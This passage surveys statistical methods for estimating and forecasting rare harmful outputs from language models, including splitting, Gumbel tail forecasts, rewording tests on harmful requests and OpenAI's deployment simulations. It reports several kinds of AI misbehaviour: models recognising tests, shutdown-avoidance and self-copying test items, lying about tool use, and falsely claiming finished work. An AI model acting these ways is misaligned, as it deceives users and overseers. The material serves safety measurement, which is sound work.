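Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) make some progress on this for a simpler kind of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They calculate how the averages, variances and higher-order statistics of the activations change from layer to layer, without running any inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer. However, the networks had random weights, and training creates structure that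 these calculations may not capture.

### Multilevel splitting

Structural engineers have long had to estimate the chance that a well-designed system fails. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, call an event rare if its probability is about 10⁻³ or less. A standard method for estimating such probabilities is multilevel splitting, which Au and Beck (2001) introduced to reliability analysis as subset simulation in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*.

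The method replaces one rare event with a series of easier ones. Let F₁, F₂ and so on up to F_m be events that each contain the next, with F_m as the failure itself. Then:

P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F_m given F_m₋₁)

A probability of 10⁻⁹ becomes nine steps of 0.1. Each step is common enough to estimate from a modest sample. The program needs a score that measures how close an input is to failure, and then proceeds as follows:

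1. Draw N random inputs and score them.
2. Set a threshold that the top tenth of the inputs pass.
3. Start from the inputs that passed and change them in small random steps, rejecting any change that takes the score below the threshold, until there are N inputs again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches the failure event.
5. Multiply the shares that passed at each level.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of runs needed for splitting and plain sampling. To estimate a probability of 10⁻⁵, splitting with 20,000 inputs per level takes about 100,000 runs, while plain sampling takes 10 million for a 10% error. By the same rules, a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes 180,000 runs with splitting and 100 billion with plain sampling.

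Errors multiply along with the probabilities. If the estimate at each of nine steps is 20% too low, the final estimate is too low by a factor of about 7.5. Choosing the thresholds from the same inputs also biases the estimate, but the bias shrinks as N grows.

A poor score can cause much larger errors. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains an exact password, and prompts with most of the password score no higher than others. The thresholds then lead the program towards prompts unrelated to the password. OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, a guide to statistical software, warns that researchers have constructed failure regions for which the method doesn't converge to the true probability. Wang and colleagues estimated how often a classifier misreads handwritten digits, and reduced the average error of their estimates by a factor of 400 to 500 by replacing the usual hand-designed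 score with one learned from examples.

The copying method that Liu and colleagues used on unfinished answers is a form of splitting with a fixed prompt. Splitting is harder to apply to prompts because text has no equivalent of a very small step. Changing one word can change the model's output completely.

### Splitting in activation space

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu avoid this problem by changing the activations instead of the text. Their score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target has the highest logit when the score is above zero.

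The method first fits a distribution to the whitened activations from 65,536 ordinary prompts. It then starts with 2,000 sets of activations and keeps roughly the highest-scoring 40% at each level, so an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. Between levels, it moves each set of activations through 900 small steps that follow the fitted distribution and keep the score from falling below the threshold.

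This method doesn't need to find a triggering prompt, but like QLD it extrapolates. It estimates the event's probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the distribution that real prompts produce. Some activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible prompt. The default fit also treats the whitened activations as independent of each other, so the method still partly relies on QLD's main assumption.

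The shape of the fitted distribution matters most in its tails, where there is little data. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal prompts and the two-layer model. When they fitted a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with only one for their default, a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. On two other prompt distributions, the choice of fitted distribution made much less difference.

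### How to score an estimate

To compare methods across many tokens, researchers need a loss function, which turns each error into a penalty. Ordinary squared error is a bad choice for rare events. The table shows the penalties under several loss functions when the true probability is 10⁻⁷. The squared errors are divided by the square of the true probability to make them readable.

| Estimate | Squared error | Squared error in log₁₀ | Itakura–Saito loss | Shifted-Power Bregman loss, α = 1.5 |
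|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 334 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.81 | 1 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 81 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

Squared error penalises an estimate of zero hardly more than one that is ten times too low, so a method that always returned zero would look good. It also gives far more weight to common events than to rare ones. Taking logarithms first solves both problems, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single estimate of zero makes the average error infinite.

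Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If q is the true probability and e the estimate, the loss is:

q/e − ln(q/e) − 1

This penalises a tenfold underestimate nearly five times as much as a tenfold overestimate, which suits a safety test where missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. But it is infinite when e is zero, and the search methods often returned zero.

To get finite scores, Wu and Hilton adjusted every estimate x to ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss for each method and prompt distribution. An estimate of zero then becomes b, a small number. Fitting the adjustment requires the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester normally doesn't have. Their ranking therefore describes how well the methods work after calibration against known probabilities.

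Parulekar and Liu propose the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which needs no such adjustment:

q^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to e

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The parameter α sets the balance between the penalties for underestimates and overestimates. At α = 1.5, underestimates and overestimates by the same factor receive about the same penalty, and at α = 2 the loss is almost identical to Itakura–Saito. The factor in front makes the penalty for a given relative error about the same for common and rare events.

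The penalty for an estimate of zero still depends on ε, a constant that the evaluator chooses. In the table, ε is 3.5 × 10⁻¹², and making it 100 times larger would cut the penalty from 334 to about 30. The choice of ε can therefore make a method that often returns zero look better or worse.

### How the choice of loss changes the winner

Parulekar and Liu repeated Wu and Hilton's test with their own method included and without the adjustment. These are the average losses, which are comparable only between rows with the same α:

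| Model | α | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Splitting has the lowest loss when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, though it only ties with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD has the lowest loss on every model. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which helps it avoid the heaviest penalties. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but some of its estimates are far too low.

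QLD also beats both search methods in every row, the reverse of Wu and Hilton's ranking. This is mainly because zeros now count as zeros, and to a lesser extent because Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the original QLD code, which improved its results.

None of these methods is accurate by everyday standards. At α = 1.5, a method whose estimates were all wrong by a factor of about 110 would have an average loss of 17, and a factor of about 1,270 would give a loss of 67. A few very large errors can raise the average a lot. For example, splitting's average loss on the two-layer model would fall from 51 to 19 without the hexadecimal prompts.

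Which method does better also depends on how rare the token is. For tokens with rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD had the lower loss on the two larger models even at α = 1.5. Splitting did better on rarer tokens, including those with enough reference hits to be fairly reliable. Splitting takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per token, so a tester with thousands of targets might run QLD on all of them and use splitting only on the most worrying.

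### From single tokens to whole answers

Deployed models have many more layers than the models in these experiments, and their users write prompts whose words depend on each other. Harm also usually comes from a long answer or a series of actions rather than a single token. ARC points out that a developer worried about one particular token could block it with a filter. Nobody has tested whether QLD or splitting on activations remains accurate in large models, and neither method can yet estimate the probability of a harmful paragraph.

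Two newer studies examine whole answers from larger models, but the events they measure are less rare. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. They found that a few values caused most of the wrong answers. On one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

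A proposal that favours such values needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than plain sampling for the same precision, with the largest reduction on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Kim and colleagues also drew some prompts from the original distribution, which limits how large any weight can become. If a tenth of the prompts come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

The measured error rates were mostly between 0.1% and 0.01%, higher than the 0.001% implied by the "99.999%" accuracy in the paper's title. The researchers left out pairs of models and problems with too few observed errors. The savings also depend on errors clustering around a few recognisable values, which harmful answers may not do.

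Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied splitting to prompts for commercial models, using only the models' answers. They represented each prompt as a list of 200 random numbers, which a fixed procedure converts into 40 tokens from a small model's vocabulary. This let them move in small steps between related prompts by changing the numbers slightly. They scored each answer by its length and targeted answers of at least 20,000 tokens, which are expensive for the provider.

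For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. At the last level, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 answers. The method agreed with plain sampling in four configurations on open models, where the researchers could use both. They make no claim about the method's accuracy for much rarer events.

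The results depended heavily on how the researchers generated the prompts. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B gave overlong answers to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to 0.9% of prompts built from another model's vocabulary. The prompts are also very unlike ordinary requests, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the probabilities as a way to compare models on the same artificial prompts, and warn against treating them as rates in real use.

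## Forecasting from tested prompts to a full deployment

The risk of forbidden content can be spread very unevenly over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has a 1% elicitation probability and the rest have none. The average is 10⁻⁵, or one hit per 100,000 answers to fresh prompts. A test of 100 random prompts has a 90% chance of missing every bad one. If it does, even 10,000 answers to each prompt, a million in total, would all be clean. A tester who treated those answers as independent would use the rule of three and put the rate below 3 × 10⁻⁶, less than a third of its true value.

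A tester can sometimes forecast better by measuring how close each prompt came to producing a hit. Knowing whether a prompt's elicitation probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion helps to predict how likely the worst prompts in a much larger set are to produce a hit. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a forecasting method from this idea.

### Three measures of risk

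Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for n prompts:

- **Worst-query risk:** the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts.
- **Behaviour frequency:** the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold.
- **Aggregate risk:** the chance of at least one hit if the model answers each of the n prompts once.

With 10,000 prompts in the opening example, the worst-query risk is almost certainly 1%, the behaviour frequency is 0.1% for any threshold below 1%, and the aggregate risk is about 9.5%.

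Worst-query risk matters most if someone can find the worst prompt and send it repeatedly. Aggregate risk can be high even if no prompt is dangerous by itself.

### Extending the tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. One of its main theorems states that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of only three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, and apply it to a score calculated from each prompt's elicitation probability p:

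ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. If its maximum follows a Gumbel distribution, the share of prompts above a high score, S(ψ), falls exponentially:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Here a is negative. The worst of n prompts should score near the value that one prompt in n exceeds, so the tester sets S(ψ) to 1/n and solves for ψ. The resulting score rises linearly with ln n, which means −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

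The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each test prompt and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one calculate the share of test prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares against the scores.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and convert the score there back into a probability.

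As an invented example, suppose the top 1% of prompts begins at a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% begins at 10⁻⁵. Between these points, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 11.5, or by a factor of 5/6. The forecast applies the same factor to every further tenfold step:

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 9.6 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
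| 100,000 (forecast) | 8.0 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce a hit about once in 3,000 answers, although the tester has seen no rate much above one in 100,000. The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. If the top 0.1% of prompts began at a rate of two in 100,000 instead, the forecast hit rate would be nearly four times as high, at about one in 770.

Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel family partly by analogy with model training. The logarithm of a model's average prediction error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the training computation increases. Drawing more prompts and keeping the worst is, like training, a kind of search, so it might follow a similar pattern. The analogy makes the choice plausible but doesn't prove it correct, and the theorem allows two other families.

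The method also works only if risk rises gradually from ordinary prompts to the worst ones. In the opening example, the probability jumps from zero to 1% for one prompt in 1,000. A test that misses those prompts yields only zeros, and no curve fitted to zeros could predict the 1% probability.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was fine-tuned to be helpful without refusing write 100,000 prompts. They removed prompts that already contained the key word of the answer. They then made forecasts from small sets of prompts and compared them with the results on much larger sets. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

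They compared their Gumbel method, which uses only the ten highest scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to the scores of all the test prompts. Typical prompts therefore determine the baseline's forecast. The table gives the average absolute error in log₁₀ units, where 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Prompts tested | Prompts in the forecast | Gumbel error | Log-normal error |
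|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 100 to 1,000 | Not applicable | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The Gumbel method was within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk 72% of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A developer who makes only one forecast can't tell which group it belongs to.

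Testing more prompts reduced the average log error for worst-query risk from 2.0 with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. With only 100 prompts, the ten highest scores are a tenth of the sample, so some of them may not belong to the extreme tail. The log-normal baseline was slightly better for the shortest extrapolation from 100 prompts, which was to 10,000.

The baseline's errors were also more dangerous, because it underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the Gumbel method tends to overestimate. In a related experiment, this overestimate grew as the forecast extended further.

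That experiment used the forecasts to decide how to spend a fixed budget on finding the most effective attack prompt. The options were a cheap model that writes many prompts and a better one that costs 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. Choosing by forecast gave the right model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast-based choice was right 79% of the time.

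The results for aggregate risk are weaker evidence about scale than one might expect from the figure of 500,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues built those larger sets by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 prompts, so the sets contained no prompts rarer than those in that pool.

### One sentence as a stand-in for harm

To save compute, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or of a keyword within it. But a prompt can make one wording more likely without making harmful answers more likely overall. The results are therefore better evidence about whether the tail can be extrapolated than about how often the models help with dangerous requests.

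Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test on real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers per prompt, counted those containing the keyword, and made forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts. Their forecasts of worst-query risk had an average log error of 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. Using the highest probability seen in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of 3.

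When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted the change 75% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often the method would predict such a change when none occurred. The test also covered much more common events than the others did, because 100 answers can't measure a probability far below 1%.

Another experiment tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prompts that were not attacks. The model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts for roles such as sales or medical assistant. The forecasts of worst-query risk had an average log error of 0.06, half that of the baseline. When no system prompt in the test had made the harmful choice more likely than not, the error was 0.19 for the forecasts and 0.28 for the baseline. A model's choice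 between two listed options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

To reduce the computation needed for repeated sampling, Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to reach the top ten, since only the top ten affect the forecast. Angell and colleagues propose replacing the fixed sentence with their importance sampling estimates.

### Rewording the same request

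A prompt's elicitation probability can change enormously when someone asks for the same thing in other words. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3, a model from xAI, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. They then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. These are two of the requests, described by category:

| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
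|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning someone over their gender | Phi-4 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.15% |
| Demeaning someone over their gender | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14% |
| Spreading xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| Spreading xenophobia | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% |
| Spreading xenophobia | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.02% | 45% |

Someone who sent Phi-4 the original request in the first row 1,000 times would have about a five-in-a-billion chance of getting at least one harmful answer. With the reworded version, the chance would be 78%. Finding no harmful answers with one wording is therefore weak evidence about the request in general.

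The table shows the highest of 25 estimates, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording. The tiny probabilities for the original wordings are also uncertain, since importance sampling can miss some of the ways a model produces harmful answers. But ordinary sampling confirmed that rewording matters. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each prompt 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of 100 original requests, and to 61% when the researchers used the most harmful rewording of each. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

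Angell and colleagues then used some of the rewordings to forecast the risk from others. They randomly put 30% of the 7,725 prompts in a test set and treated the remaining 70% as the deployment. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, then the chance that the worst of n new prompts exceeds τ is:

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For instance, if 99% of the tested prompts are at or below τ, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one above τ. The forecasts matched the results on the remaining prompts well.

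This test was easier than forecasting for a real deployment because the split was random, so nearly every request in the deployment set also had several rewordings in the test set. The result shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but it doesn't show that the method works for new subjects. The method also uses only the probabilities seen in the test and doesn't extrapolate the tail beyond them, so if no tested prompt exceeds τ, the formula gives a risk of zero for any number of new prompts.

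### When the prompts change

Both methods assume that the tested prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens if this assumption fails. They suggest building the test set from past usage or a small trial release, which helps only if future users behave like past ones.

Attackers are unlikely to choose prompts at random. The prompts in these experiments were all written in advance, whereas a real attacker can read a refusal and change the next prompt. By rewording a request repeatedly, an attacker can find the worst prompt in far fewer tries than random sampling would take. A forecast for 100,000 random prompts could therefore greatly underestimate what an attacker achieves with 100 chosen ones.

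Forecasting for a full deployment can also require extrapolating much further than the experiments did. They covered deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test, while going from 1,000 tested prompts to a day of ChatGPT traffic, at 2.5 billion messages, is a jump of more than six. Jones and colleagues argue that this requires only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The extra distance on the plot is indeed short, but ten points from a small test provide little evidence about whether the line stays straight that far, and the method gives no margin of error.

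A developer can reduce these problems by continuing to measure after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and updating the forecast as more prompts arrive. The prompts would then come from real users, and each forecast would have to reach only a short way ahead.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The model can therefore tell the two apart when asked, which is a reason to prefer real conversations as test prompts, although the result doesn't show that the model behaves better in every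 test.

### Checking forecasts against real traffic

Williams and colleagues use such conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, and then check the forecast after release. They call the method deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
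3. Use a grading model to label the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and take the share of flagged answers as the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's answers to real users.

The forecast is a population average. It requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it can measure only events common enough to appear in the sample. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 categories over several releases of GPT-5 models. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged answers per 100,000:

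| Category | Previous model's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. Its actual rate was 21 times the forecast, the largest error for this model.

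Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between the predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some categories are over 100 times as common as others, and any method that gets their rough order right will have a high correlation.

Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. When the rate for a category of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual test in 7. Three of the usual test's six failures were ties for extremism, because it found no unsafe answers from either model. Across all 27 changes, including small ones, the simulation was right 20 times and the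 usual test 16.

The simulation did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, which is that nothing will change. It was more accurate for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will change, so it makes sense to investigate where the two forecasts disagree.

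The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered a second set before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected errors in the baselines, which reduced the simulation's advantage.

#### Where the errors came from

To separate the causes of error, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own deployment. Because the model and the source of the prompts were the same, any difference from its actual rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without the simulation's faults, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it.

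The change in prompts between consecutive versions of ChatGPT was therefore a fairly small source of error. Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold when a model gains new tools or other abilities that change how people use it. In a typical category, the rate varied more over the weeks under a single model than it changed between models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The researchers now think that using only the most recent conversations would probably give better forecasts.

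Tools are hard to simulate because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as files or websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment on OpenAI employees' coding tasks, another model with access to the original code and past results invented the tools' responses. A model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair did no better than chance.

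The check after release also has a weakness, because the same grader labels the simulated and the real answers. Its mistakes affect both and can make the forecast look accurate. The check shows that the simulation predicts how often the grader will flag an answer, which may differ from how often the model misbehaves.

#### Rare events remain out of reach

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and correcting for it, but they haven't yet tested this. In a post about the method, OpenAI says traditional tests are better for rare but severe risks.

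The researchers also searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of cases, assuming the search would find any that appeared at least ten times. At 2.5 billion answers a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur about 70,000 times a day.

#### Published forecasts

OpenAI now includes forecasts of this kind in its safety reports. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 answers and a rise in forbidden sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. When OpenAI simulated the previous model on its own traffic, the typical error was a factor of 1.2. This error reflects only the quality of the simulation, so the error of a real forecast could be larger.

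OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A developer can avoid this by keeping the old grader and settings until the check is complete.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also gives scores on deliberately difficult prompts, but warns against treating those scores as estimates of how often failures occur in normal use.

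### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders don't have access to a company's recent conversations, but they can run the same kind of simulation on public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested this with about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates for recent OpenAI models were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11.

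Williams and colleagues compared the two sources and found that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat was less useful for predicting which of two models would do better in a category. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The old conversations worked worst for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these six categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. They also give an average error of only 3.6 times for all eight categories of misalignment, so the two figures must come from different calculations, and the 37 is only a rough guide. Errors were probably larger in the six categories because people now use chatbots for work that hardly appears in WildChat, where about two-thirds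 of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.
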